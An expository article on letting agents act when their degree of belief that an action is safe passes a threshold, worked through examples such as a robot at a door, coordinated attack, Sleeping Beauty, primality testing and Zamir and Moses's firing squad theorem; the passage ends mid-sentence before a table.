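# Acting only when probably safe: probability thresholds in place of knowledge

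## From knowing that an action is safe to being confident enough

A probability threshold for action is a rule that lets an agent act only if it assigns a probability of at least θ (theta) to the action being safe. The agent can be a robot, a program on a network or a person, and the designer chooses θ, for instance 0.95. This relaxes a stricter rule, that an agent act only when it knows the action is safe. Under the stricter rule, an agent may never act at all if its sensors err or messages go missing. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of separate computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, have worked with formal models of knowledge since the 1980s.

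Courts face the same choice. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, observes that if a legal system must never jail an innocent person, a judge who jails a defendant must know that the defendant committed the crime. Actual courts require less than knowledge. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, interpret "beyond a reasonable doubt" as requiring very strong belief in guilt, and the "balance of probabilities" in British civil cases as requiring that one account be more likely than its opposite. Engineers face the problem in machines with unreliable sensors. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of methods for checking random systems against formal requirements, lists autonomous systems with such sensors among the uses of models in which an agent sees only part of the state.

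### A doorway, its runs and what the robot knows

A robot stands in front of a door, which is either clear or blocked and stays that way. Passing is safe exactly when the door is clear. Before the robot looks, the probability that the door is clear is 0.9. The robot's sensor reads "clear" with probability 0.95 if the door is clear and with probability 0.10 if it is blocked, and successive readings are independent given the door's state.

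A *run* is one complete possible history of the system. If the robot takes a single reading, there are four runs, one for each pairing of a door state with a reading. The robot's *local state* is all the information it has at a given moment, here the readings so far. Moses's rule of thumb is that the local state should contain whatever the agent may use to decide what to do.

An agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with its local state. Knowledge in this sense is ascribed from outside and doesn't require the agent to think. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bed lamp. A switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is dark. If the model includes a run in which the bulb has burnt out, a switch in the ON position doesn't know that the lamp is lit. So what an agent knows depends on which runs the modeller counts as possible. For example, someone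 who sends a message over a perfectly reliable line knows a moment later that it has arrived, but wouldn't know this in the same run if the system allowed messages to go missing.

The robot at the door never knows that the door is clear. A blocked door produces ten "clear" readings in a row with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so there is still a possible run in which the door is blocked and the robot has the same local state. The same holds for any finite string of readings. If the robot may pass only when it knows the door is clear, it will wait forever.

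Moses proved that a robot required never to enter a blocked doorway must know that the doorway is clear before it enters, even if its specification doesn't mention knowledge. His theorem covers what he calls conscious actions, those for which the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs them. If some fact is a necessary condition for such an action, then knowing that fact is also a necessary condition. To see why, suppose the robot enters without knowing that the doorway is clear. Then there is another possible situation in which the robot has the same local state but the doorway is blocked. Since the local state determines the action, the robot enters there too and violates the requirement. Moses's everyday example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers in good credit. When the machine can't reach the rest of the bank, it turns away Alice, who has plenty of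 money in her account, even though its specification mentions only her balance.

### Prior and degree of belief

Knowledge gives every compatible run a veto, however improbable the run is. To weigh runs against one another one needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the runs before the agent has observed anything. The prior probability of a run is the probability of its starting point multiplied by the probability of each step after it. For the doorway with one reading:

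| Door | Reading | Prior probability of the run |
|---|---|---|
| clear | "clear" | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| clear | "blocked" | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| blocked | "clear" | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| blocked | "blocked" | 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090 |

*Conditioning* the prior on a piece of information means discarding the runs that contradict it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The probability of U given V is μ(U | V) = μ(U and V) / μ(V), where μ is the prior. An agent's *degree of belief* in a fact is the probability of that fact after conditioning on the agent's local state. A robot that has read "clear" is in one of two runs, whose probabilities add up to 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865. The door is clear in the first run, so the robot's degree of belief that the door is clear is 0.855/0.865, or about 0.988. If the sensor had read "blocked", that degree of belief would be 0.045/0.135,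 or one third.

If the prior is accurate, these probabilities match frequencies. Over many repetitions, the door is clear in about 98.8% of the runs in which the robot assigns a probability of 0.988 to its being clear. This agreement is called *calibration*. If the prior is wrong, the robot still arrives at 0.988, but the door is clear in a different proportion of those runs.

The threshold rule thus requires more information from the modeller than the knowledge rule does. A list of the possible runs is enough to determine what the robot knows, but somebody must also supply the 0.9 to determine what it believes. When a feature of the starting situation has no probability because an unspecified outside process fixes it, Zamir and Moses treat an agent's belief about that feature as undefined. Following earlier work, they fix all such choices in advance and study each resulting system separately.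 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* describes logics of this family as neutral about the nature of probability, so the 0.9 may be a frequency in a building full of doors or somebody's considered opinion.

### The whole system, and a finite description of it

*Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) combines these pieces in a *probabilistic interpreted system*. This is a set of runs with a record, at each moment, of which basic facts are true, along with a local state and a probability space for each agent. A probability space is a set of possibilities together with a probability for each subset that has one. In the systems the paper studies, all agents start from the same prior, and each agent's probability space at a given moment comes from conditioning that prior on its local state. This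 works because agents always know what time it is and every local state that can occur has a prior probability above zero, so conditioning never involves dividing by zero.

A system that runs forever has infinitely many moments and usually infinitely many runs, so no program can take it as input. Van der Meyden and Patra instead use a finite description called a *partially observed Markov chain*. It consists of a finite set of states, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from each state to another, a list of the basic facts true in each state, and a function for each agent that gives the signal it receives in each state, which is all the agent sees.

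In this definition the state fully determines the signal, so the state has to include the sensor's errors. The doorway becomes a chain with four states, one for each pair of door and reading in the table, and the table's last column gives their starting probabilities. At each step the door stays the same and the sensor gives a new reading, which is "clear" with probability 0.95 or 0.10 depending on the door. The robot's signal contains only the reading.

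The last decision is how much the agent remembers. Under *perfect recall*, its local state is the whole sequence of signals received so far. Under what van der Meyden and Patra call the clock semantics, it is only the time and the current signal. Suppose the robot's sensor at the door reads "blocked" and then "clear". A robot with perfect recall assigns probability 0.826 to the door being clear (0.04275/0.05175). A robot that has forgotten the first reading assigns 0.988, the same as if the second reading had been the only one. Both have conditioned correctly on the information they hold.

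Van der Meyden states in the lecture slides *Knowledge and Probability* that, with perfect recall, an agent's probabilities at one moment are its probabilities at the previous moment, conditioned on what it has just observed. For example, a second "clear" after the first raises the robot's confidence from 0.988 to 0.9988.

### The two rules side by side

| | Knowledge rule | Belief requirement |
|---|---|---|
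| Formula | acts implies K(safe) | acts implies Pr(safe) ≥ θ |
| Condition for acting | the action is safe in every run compatible with the local state | runs in which the action is safe make up at least a share θ of the prior probability of all runs compatible with the local state |
| What the modeller supplies | the possible runs | the possible runs, a prior over them, and θ |
| The robot after one "clear" reading, θ = 0.95 | may not pass | may pass, since 0.988 ≥ 0.95 |

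Here K(safe) means that the agent knows the action is safe, and Pr(safe) is its degree of belief that the action is safe. Both rules permit action but never require it, so a robot that never moves satisfies both. It therefore helps to track the *action rate*, the probability that the agent acts under a given rule. Under the knowledge rule, the robot's action rate is zero. If it takes one reading and passes whenever the belief requirement with θ = 0.95 allows it to, its action rate is 0.865.

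The belief requirement constrains the agent at each moment when it acts. A designer could instead set a *success-rate requirement*, under which the action must be safe with probability at least θ among the runs in which the agent acts. In the door example, both probabilities are 0.988 because the robot passes in only one local state. They differ when an agent acts in several local states with different degrees of belief, as in the firing squad example below.

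The notation for writing such rules inside a logic comes from Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*. They added formulas for "agent i gives φ probability at least b" to the existing language of knowledge, which had formulas for "agent i knows φ". *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) describes the language as also allowing weighted sums of probabilities, so it can express that an agent finds a clear door at least twice as likely as a blocked one. Knowledge and probability formulas can also be nested. For example, one can write that a supervisor knows that the robot gives a probability of at least 0.95 to the door being clear. This can be true even if neither of them knows whether the door is clear.

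Tomović and colleagues use a further operator for "agent i knows that the probability of φ is at least r". In the systems described above, this operator adds nothing for the agent's own beliefs, because the local state fixes the agent's degree of belief and so the agent always knows it. Fagin and Halpern's models are more general and let an agent be unsure which probability space applies to it, which matters for the tossed coin.

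### What a threshold gives up

Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, list the axioms of the combined language. One axiom for knowledge says that K(φ) implies φ, meaning that whatever an agent knows is true. The axioms for probability require that no probability be negative, that a logical truth get probability 1, and that probabilities add up properly. None of them allows us to infer that something is true because its probability is high, and none could. In the third row of the table of runs, the robot has read "clear", believes to degree 0.988 that it may pass, satisfies the belief requirement, and drives into a blocked door. This happens in one run out of a hundred. Raising θ makes such runs rarer but requires more readings, and some will remain as long as the robot passes after finitely many readings from this sensor.

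Conjunction fails as well. An agent that knows φ and knows ψ also knows "φ and ψ", because both hold in every situation compatible with its local state. Suppose instead that it believes each to degree 0.99. Additivity, which van der Meyden's slides list as an axiom, splits the probability of φ into two parts:

Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ) = Pr(φ) = 0.99.

The probability that φ holds and ψ fails is at most 0.01, the total probability that ψ fails. Since φ has probability 0.99, "φ and ψ" has probability at least 0.98, and exactly 0.98 if φ and ψ never fail together. In that case, an agent with θ = 0.99 may act on either fact alone but not on both together. Each further fact with probability 0.99 lowers the guaranteed minimum by another 0.01, so it reaches zero at a hundred facts.

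This matters in practice for a robot with a route to follow. Suppose the route has ten doors like the first, independent of one another, and the robot gets one "clear" reading at each. Every door passes the 0.95 test, but the probability that all ten are clear is 0.988 to the tenth power, or about 0.89. A designer who cares about the whole route therefore has to apply the threshold to the route. A crude way to do this door by door is to divide the permitted doubt of 0.05 equally among the doors. If each door is clear with probability at least 0.995, then all ten are clear with probability at least 0.95, whether or not they are independent. Two "clear" readings per door are enough to reach 0.995.

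Setting θ = 1 is often equivalent to requiring knowledge. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that, in the systems generated by their finite chains, an agent knows a fact exactly when it gives the fact probability 1, provided that the history up to the present determines whether the fact is true. Any finite history that can occur has a probability above zero, so a single possible exception brings the fact's probability below 1. "The door is clear" is a fact of this kind, so a robot with θ = 1 is as stuck as one that follows the knowledge rule.

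When a fact concerns the unlimited future, however, an agent can give it probability 1 without knowing it. Van der Meyden and Patra describe a chain that starts in a state where some fact q is true and at each step either stays there or moves to a state where q is false. The agent does not know that q will eventually be false, because the chain could stay in the first state for ever. But that run has probability zero, so the agent gives probability 1 to "eventually not q". If the chance of staying is one half at each step, for example, the chance of staying for n steps is one half to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows. The same applies to the robot if it takes sensor readings for ever. Even a clear door yields a "blocked" reading one time in twenty, so the robot gives probability 1 to getting at least one such reading, but it does not know that it will, because every reading could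 be "clear". For a requirement such as "the robot will eventually reach its charger", a threshold of 1 can therefore permit an action that the knowledge rule forbids.

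## The tossed coin: whose probability counts

For the robot at the door, conditioning the prior on one "clear" reading gives a single probability, 0.988. *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) examines what it means for an agent to believe something with probability 0.99, because earlier papers had computed such probabilities from quite different probability spaces. It interprets each choice of space through a betting game, and the right choice depends on what the person offering the bet knows.

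Halpern's *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems* gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin and presumably sees how it lands. Agents 2 and 3 watch the toss and know the coin is fair, but don't see the outcome. What probability should agent 2 give to heads once the coin has landed?

One answer is 1/2, because that was the probability before the toss and agent 2 has learned nothing about the outcome since. But the coin has already landed, so another answer is that the probability is either 0 or 1 and agent 2 doesn't know which.

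Both answers use the same two runs, heads and tails, each with prior probability 1/2, and agent 2 has the same local state in both. The answer is 1/2 if both runs belong to a single probability space. If each run has its own space, the answer is "0 or 1", because heads has probability 1 in one space and 0 in the other. Agent 2 then doesn't know which space applies to it, which Fagin and Halpern's models allow.

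Suppose someone offers agent 2 a bet that costs $1 and pays $2 if the coin landed heads. If agent 3 makes the offer, agent 2 breaks even on average, because agent 3 doesn't know the outcome either and can't base the offer on it. But agent 1 knows the outcome and can offer the bet only after tails, so agent 2 loses $1 every time it accepts. Raising the payoff to $1,000 wouldn't help, since agent 1 would still offer the bet only after tails. Halpern therefore considers 1/2 the appropriate probability of heads when agent 2 bets against agent 3, and "0 or 1" the best agent 2 can say when it bets against agent 1.

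### Which bets are safe

Halpern and Tuttle's general result covers any agent, any opponent and any fact φ. Every bet costs $1, and the agent accepts a bet on φ whenever it pays at least 1/α dollars, for some α between 0 and 1. The opponent may use any strategy for offering bets, or offering none, that depends only on its own local state. The agent's rule is *safe* if the agent at least breaks even on average against every such strategy.

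The matching probability space contains the situations compatible with the local states of both the agent and the opponent, and its probabilities come from conditioning the prior on those situations. The agent may not know which of several such spaces it is in. Halpern and Tuttle proved that the rule is safe exactly when the agent knows that φ has probability at least α in whichever space applies.

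The proof relies on the opponent's local state, and therefore the offer, being constant within each space. If the offer pays b dollars and φ has probability p in that space, the agent's expected gain is pb − 1. This is at least zero when p ≥ α and b ≥ 1/α. If p < α in some space that the agent considers possible, the opponent can offer 1/α dollars there and nothing elsewhere, and the agent loses on average.

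The result also covers opponents who know a little more than the agent. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, the agent sees nothing, and the opponent learns only whether the number is above three. An even number has probability 1/3 among 1, 2 and 3, and 2/3 among 4, 5 and 6. The agent should demand $3 for a $1 bet on "even", although $2 would be enough against an opponent who had also seen nothing. When the opponent knows nothing the agent doesn't, the space comes from conditioning on the agent's local state, and the probability is the agent's degree of belief as defined earlier.

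### Choices that have no probability

Now suppose agent 1 starts with an input bit. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin if the bit is 0, and a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 if the bit is 1. Nobody has specified a probability for the bit, and agent 2 doesn't know its value.

So there is no single probability of heads. If the bit were 1 with probability q, heads would have probability 1/2 + q/6, but the description of the system doesn't specify q. Treating the two values of the bit as equally likely gives 7/12, or about 0.583, but that figure is wrong if whoever supplies the bit always supplies a 0. Even after the coin lands heads, the probability that the bit was 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on q.

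Halpern and Tuttle therefore fix every choice that lacks a probability before computing any probabilities. They call a full specification of these choices an *adversary*, even if no one is hostile. If an outside process reacts to events, the adversary is a strategy that specifies the process's next choice after each possible history. Once the adversary is fixed, only chance remains, and the runs have ordinary probabilities. The example has two adversaries, one for each value of the bit. Agent 2 knows only what holds under both, which is that heads has probability at least 1/2 and at most 2/3. It may therefore act on heads if θ = 0.5 but not if θ = 0.6.

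Some facts have the same probability under every adversary. If agent 1 tosses the fair coin regardless of the bit, and heads counts as 1, then the coin matches the bit with probability 1/2 whether the bit is 0 or 1. Designers of randomised algorithms look for guarantees like this, which hold for each input separately.

### What a primality test guarantees

Cryptographic software often needs to check whether a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number, called a base, and checks an arithmetic condition that every prime satisfies. A composite number (one with smaller factors) satisfies the condition for at most about a quarter of the bases, so it passes t rounds with independent random bases with probability at most (1/4)^t. For four rounds this bound is 1/256, so for every number the test is right with probability above 99%.

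The probability here applies only to the choice of bases. Halpern notes that one doesn't want to assume some probability that the input will be 127,531 when proving such an algorithm correct. Any particular input is either prime or not.

So the guarantee doesn't mean that a number that passes the test is prime with probability 99%. If someone submits only composites, every number that passes is composite, even though the test errs on at most one submission in 256. A prior over the inputs would give the probability that a passing number is prime. About one in 355 random odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. If every composite passed with probability 1/256, a number that passed would be prime with probability only about 0.42.

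Most composites fail the test much more often than this bound requires, so a few rounds are enough for random inputs. Software that relies on this is vulnerable when someone else chooses the number. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose documented error rate was below 2⁻⁸⁰. They constructed 2,048-bit composites that it accepted as prime with probability 1/16. The documented rate assumed random inputs, and OpenSSL used fewer rounds for larger numbers. Getting the error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰ for every possible input takes 40 rounds with random bases.

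The bases must also be unpredictable. Albrecht and colleagues found that GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, started its random number generator in the same state each time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. An attacker could work them out in advance, so the formula (1/4)^t no longer applied. Albrecht's team built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed up to 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson (2020) later designed a test that takes only the number as input and is correct with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ for all inputs.

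### An agent that does not know the time

The robot at the door always knows how many readings it has taken, but many computers on a network have no shared clock. An agent that doesn't know the time may be unable to distinguish several moments of the same run, and a probability for each run doesn't determine how much weight to give each of those moments.

Suppose agent 1 tosses a fair coin once a second for ten seconds, and agent 2, who has no clock and sees none of the tosses, bets that the latest toss landed heads. At any fixed second, the probability of winning is 1/2. But if an opponent who sees the tosses picks the moment of the bet, the opponent can wait for tails, and agent 2 wins only if all ten tosses land heads, which has probability 1/1,024. Someone who wanted agent 2 to win could wait for heads instead, raising the probability to 1,023/1,024. Halpern and Tuttle treat the moment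 of the bet as chosen by a further adversary, and the agent's guarantee depends on which such adversaries the modeller allows.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) applies the same model to a well-known puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they give her a drug that makes her forget each waking. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Halpern and Tuttle's method keeps the probability of each run and divides it among the wakings in that run, which gives 1/2. The philosopher Adam Elga defended 1/3, which comes from giving each waking the full probability of its run and then rescaling so the total is 1.

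The two methods can differ enough to change whether an agent may act. In a variant that Halpern discusses, the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, but tails leads to 9,900 wakings. Halpern and Tuttle's method gives heads a probability of 0.99 at each waking, whereas Elga's gives about 0.01. If an action is safe only after heads and θ = 0.95, the agent may act under Halpern and Tuttle's method but not under Elga's.

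Halpern defends his and Tuttle's method by pointing out that agents with perfect recall who use it change their beliefs about runs only by conditioning. Under Elga's method, Beauty's probability for heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, even though she always knew that she would wake. Betting arguments don't decide between the two methods. If Beauty gives heads 1/2 at each waking, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can sell her bets that lose her $5 however the coin lands. But Halpern constructs a similar sure loss for a Beauty who gives heads 1/3, using a bet that pays out only once per experiment. Which method suits a safety rule depends on what counts as a failure. If each unsafe action does separate damage, a run with 9,900 of them should weigh more than a run with one, as it does under Elga's method. If the first unsafe action does all the damage, the probability of the run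 matters more.

### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Tuttle use the coordinated attack problem to show how much the choice of probability space matters. Two generals, A and B, want either to attack together or not to attack at all, but their messengers may get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990) showed that such agreement requires common knowledge, meaning that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The generals can't reach common knowledge because their messengers may get lost, so they can never attack if certainty is required.

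Suppose instead that each messenger gets lost with probability 1/2, independently of the others. General A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, A sends ten messengers to B and later attacks. If it lands tails, A does nothing. B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. The plan fails only if the coin lands heads and all ten messengers get lost, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.0005. In a second version, B also sends one messenger back to report whether any messengers arrived, but A follows the original plan regardless of the report.

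| Probability space | Without B's report | With B's report |
|---|---|---|
| all runs, before anything happens | coordination has probability 0.9995 | coordination has probability 0.9995 |
| conditioned on each general's own information | at least 0.999 for both generals at all times | can fall to 0 for A |
| against an opponent who has seen everything so far | can be 0 | can be 0 |

The two versions differ in the second row because of the report. There is a chance of about one in 4,096 that A tosses heads, all ten messengers get lost and B's messenger gets through. A then attacks despite knowing that B will stay put. The protocol with the report therefore meets a 0.99 requirement on the success rate but not on belief. Both versions fail against the fully informed opponent, because A can't rule out that all ten messengers got lost, in which case coordination already has probability 0. Only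 a plan that is certain to succeed would pass, and the generals can't be certain of success.

These figures assume that messengers get lost at random. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a version in which an adversary fixes the inputs and decides which messages arrive, without seeing the agents' random choices. Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1. If anyone has a 0, all must decide 0. If everyone has a 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. In an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch, one agent draws a secret key k at random from 1 to R, where R is the number of rounds of messages. Each agent tracks its level, which is 1 once it knows all the inputs, 2 once it knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An agent decides 1 if it knows the key, knows that all inputs are 1 and has reached level k.

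Two agents disagree only if one has level k and another has level k − 1. The adversary can make levels differ by one, but it has to guess k to cause disagreement, and it guesses correctly with probability 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no algorithm can do better. They build a chain of runs from one in which no message arrives to one in which every message arrives. For each pair of neighboring runs, some agent can't tell the two apart, so it must decide 1 with equal probability in both. Decision probabilities can therefore change only gradually along the chain.

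The agents therefore need 100 rounds to keep the probability of disagreement down to 0.01. An adversary who could see the key could cut off messages at exactly the right point and force disagreement every time. When messengers get lost independently with probability 1/2, seven messengers in a single round are enough to give both generals a degree of belief above 0.99.

### Who sends the robot to the door

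The same issue arises for the robot, which may pass after one "clear" reading when θ = 0.95. Suppose a dispatcher can see the doors and sends the robot only to blocked ones. The sensor wrongly reads "clear" at one in ten of them, and the robot drives into every door it tries to pass. It has conditioned correctly on its readings, but its prior was for doors in general, not the ones the dispatcher chose.

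Requests can change the probability that a door is clear even if nobody means any harm. Suppose people in the building handle nine out of ten clear doors themselves and leave the robot the rest, along with all the blocked ones. A "clear" reading then has weight 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855 for clear doors and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 for blocked ones. The door is therefore clear with probability 0.0855 / 0.0955 ≈ 0.895, which is too low for the robot to pass. A designer who knows these proportions can treat the request as an observation, add it to the robot's local state and condition on it. If nobody knows how the requests arise, the person who makes them is an adversary in Halpern and Tuttle's sense.

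If the robot guards against the best-informed adversary, however, it never moves. Someone who has seen everything so far knows whether the door is clear, so in each of the resulting spaces "clear" has probability 0 or 1. To be sure that this probability is at least θ, for any θ above zero, the robot must rule out every situation in which the door is blocked. The knowledge rule imposes the same requirement.

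## The firing squad: confidence when acting versus success overall

Zamir and Moses turned the coordinated attack with B's report into a smaller example, the relaxed firing squad, to work out how an agent's degree of belief when it acts relates to how often its actions succeed. Alice, the agent in the firing squad, acts in three local states, whereas the robot at the door passes in only one.

Alice and Bob exchange messages in rounds, and both always know the time. Each message is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and otherwise arrives in the same round. Alice starts with a bit called go, which is 1 with probability 0.5. If go = 0, neither of them may fire. If go = 1, they should try to fire together. Among the runs in which Alice fires, Bob must fire at the same moment with probability at least 0.95. This is a success-rate requirement with θ = 0.95, where the condition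 is "Bob fires at the same moment" instead of "the action is safe".

Their protocol has three rounds:

1. If go = 1, Alice sends Bob two messages. If go = 0, she sends nothing and never fires.
2. Bob answers "Yes" if at least one message reached him and "No" if none did.
3. If go = 1, Alice fires, whatever she has heard from Bob. Bob fires if he answered "Yes".

Both of Alice's messages get lost with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When go = 1, Alice always fires and Bob fires with her in 99% of runs, so the protocol comfortably meets the requirement.

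### What Alice believes when she fires

After Alice sees that go = 1, four things can happen, but she can distinguish only three cases because a lost "Yes" and a lost "No" leave her in the same local state.

| What happens | Probability when go = 1 | What Alice hears | Her degree of belief that Bob fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| a message reaches Bob and his "Yes" arrives | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | "Yes" | 1 |
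| a message reaches Bob and his "Yes" gets lost | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | nothing | 0.99 |
| no message reaches Bob and his "No" arrives | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | "No" | 0 |
| no message reaches Bob and his "No" gets lost | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | nothing | 0.99 |

If Alice hears nothing, she is in the second or the fourth row, and her degree of belief is 0.099/(0.099 + 0.001) = 0.99. That was also her degree of belief before Bob answered. "Yes" and "No" get lost equally often, so silence is no evidence of which one he sent.

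A belief requirement with θ = 0.95 would forbid Alice from firing after a "No", because she is then certain that Bob won't fire. The protocol has her fire anyway, which happens in 0.9% of the runs in which she fires. It therefore violates the belief requirement, but it still satisfies the success-rate requirement with the same θ.

Now take her average degree of belief over the runs in which she fires:

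0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.891 + 0.099 = 0.99.

This equals the success rate exactly.

### Why the average belief equals the success rate

The main theorem in Zamir and Moses's paper is that this equality holds in general. Let φ be the condition that should hold when the agent acts. Under assumptions described in the next few paragraphs, the probability of φ among the runs in which the agent acts equals the agent's expected degree of belief in φ when it acts. "Expected" means averaged over those runs, weighted by their probability.

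The proof splits the runs in which the agent acts according to the local state in which it does so. By the law of total probability,

Pr(φ | acts) = sum over local states ℓ of Pr(acts in ℓ | acts) × Pr(φ | acts in ℓ).

The last factor is the probability of φ given that the agent is in ℓ and acts there, whereas the agent's degree of belief is the probability of φ given only that the agent is in ℓ. If acting in ℓ does not change the probability of φ, the two are equal, and the sum is the average degree of belief. For Alice, the three terms of the sum are those in the calculation above.

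The split works only if the agent acts at most once in each run, so that every run in which it acts belongs to exactly one local state. This requirement is only slightly restrictive, because if a robot passes several doors, a modeller can treat "passes its third door" as a separate action. Zamir and Moses also assume finitely many runs, a single prior and agents who know the time. The last assumption avoids the difficulties that arise when agents forget or lose track of time, as in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

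The equality doesn't depend on how much the agent learns before acting. Suppose Bob saves a message by answering "Yes" when he has heard from Alice and otherwise staying silent. Alice now hears nothing with probability 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109, and her degree of belief is then 0.099/0.109, or about 0.908. This is below the 0.95 threshold, so she meets the threshold in 89.1% of the runs in which she fires, compared with 99.1% before. Her average degree of belief when she fires is still 0.891 + 0.109 × 0.908 = 0.99, because Bob fires as often as he did before.

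Zamir and Moses report that Fischer and Zuck (1988), in *Reasoning about uncertainty in fault-tolerant distributed systems*, had already stated that if a deterministic protocol coordinates an attack with probability p, then A's "average" belief that B is attacking, when A attacks, is at least p. Their result concerned two particular examples, and Zamir and Moses add that, on a closer reading, the property Fischer and Zuck called average belief amounts to the success-rate requirement itself. A year later the game theorists Monderer and Samet proved a related result for a static setting without actions: if an agent's expected degree of belief in something is at least p, then the prior probability of that thing is also at least p. The new theorem covers arbitrary conditions and agents that choose their actions at random. Zamir and Moses acknowledge that its mathematics is old, and they credit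 Halpern with suggesting that it is a form of Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for combining the probabilities of an event under each possible outcome of an experiment.

### When confidence at every action is enough

A designer who imposes the belief requirement presumably also hopes for a success rate of at least θ. The theorem guarantees this, because the success rate is the average of the agent's degrees of belief when it acts, and if each of them is at least θ, so is their average. This holds however many local states the agent acts in and however often it reaches each of them.

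This argument needs the assumption about acting and φ, which Zamir and Moses call *local-state independence*. Within each local state, φ and the action must be independent in the ordinary statistical sense:

Pr(φ | ℓ) × Pr(acts | ℓ) = Pr(φ and acts | ℓ).

They show what goes wrong without it by describing an agent that has only one local state to act in. The agent tosses a fair coin and, depending on the outcome, performs either α or some other action. Let φ be the condition "the agent is not performing α". At the moment of choice the agent doesn't know how the coin will land, so its degree of belief in φ is 1/2. It therefore satisfies a belief requirement with θ = 0.5 whenever it performs α. But φ is false every time, so the success rate is zero.

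A more biased coin widens the gap. If the agent performs α with probability 0.01, its degree of belief in φ is 0.99 each time, and the success rate is still zero. The same failure can occur with any threshold below 1.

The condition in this example is contrived, but Zamir and Moses point out that the same failure can occur when the action is to send a message and the condition concerns what the recipient does later. Suppose a robot near a blind corner sounds its horn with probability 0.01, and someone round the corner steps out if and only if they hear it. Before choosing, the robot assigns probability 0.99 to the person staying put. Yet whenever it sounds the horn, the person steps out. The robot's degree of belief was correct before it chose, but choosing to sound the horn changes the probability that the person stays put.

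Either of two conditions rules this out. The first is that the agent's local state determines whether it acts, so an observer who knows that state learns nothing more from seeing the agent act. The robot at the corner could meet this condition by tossing its coin one step earlier and recording the result. Its local state would then include the decision to sound the horn, its degree of belief that the person will stay put would drop to zero, and the belief requirement would stop it. The second is that the history up to the moment of action already determines whether φ is true. An agent's random choice depends only on its local state, so it can be correlated with an already fixed fact only through that state. "The door is clear" is such a fact, so a robot can decide at random whether to pass and still get the guarantee.

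Most requirements that engineers write satisfy one condition or the other. The exceptions are predictions about how someone or something will respond to an action the agent chooses at random.

### When success doesn't require confidence

Alice's protocol shows that an agent can meet a success-rate requirement without always meeting the belief requirement, though she falls short in only 0.9% of the runs in which she fires. Zamir and Moses prove that an agent can fall short far more often, by constructing one that has a success rate of 0.95 but hardly ever has a degree of belief of at least 0.95 when it acts.

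In their construction a sender holds a bit, which is 1 with probability p. The agent receives one message from the sender and then acts, whatever the message was. The action succeeds if the bit is 1. If the bit is 0, the sender always sends an ordinary message. If the bit is 1, the sender usually sends the same ordinary message, but with probability ε/p sends a special one instead. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 there are three runs:

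| Bit | Message | Probability of the run | Degree of belief that the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary | 0.05 | 0.9495 |
| 1 | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.9495 |
| 1 | special | 0.01 | 1 |

After the ordinary message, the agent's degree of belief is 0.94/0.99 ≈ 0.9495. The success rate is 0.95, since the agent always acts and the bit is 1 in 95% of runs. Yet the agent's degree of belief reaches 0.95 in only 1% of runs. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there is no minimum share of runs in which the agent must meet the threshold. The agent must still meet it in some runs, because if every degree of belief were below 0.95, their average, which equals the success rate, would be too.

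The shortfall in this example is only about 0.0005, and it shrinks as ε does. The example works because the threshold equals the prior probability. If the sender never used the special message, the ordinary one would carry no information. The agent's degree of belief would then be 0.95 in every run, and a belief requirement with θ = 0.95 would let it act every time. By adding a message that arrives once in a hundred runs and contains only good news, the sender cuts the share of runs in which the agent may act from 100% to 1%. This behavior is undesirable in a safety rule, but it is a consequence of any sharp threshold on belief. A designer who finds an agent refusing to act in nearly every run should check how close its usual degree of belief is to θ.

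Alice seldom falls short of the threshold but misses it completely when she does, while the second agent nearly always falls short, but only slightly. Zamir and Moses also have a theorem that limits how far an agent can go in falling short both often and by a lot. If the success rate is at least 1 − δε, then the agent's degree of belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a share 1 − δ of the runs in which it acts.

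To see why, let the agent's doubt be 1 minus its degree of belief. By the main theorem, its average doubt when acting equals its failure rate. If its doubt exceeded ε in more than a share δ of the runs in which it acts, those runs alone would make the average doubt, and so the failure rate, exceed δε.

A designer can choose how to split a given failure rate between δ and ε. For a success rate of 0.99, δε is 0.01, and the theorem gives the following guarantees. The last column shows Alice's actual figures.

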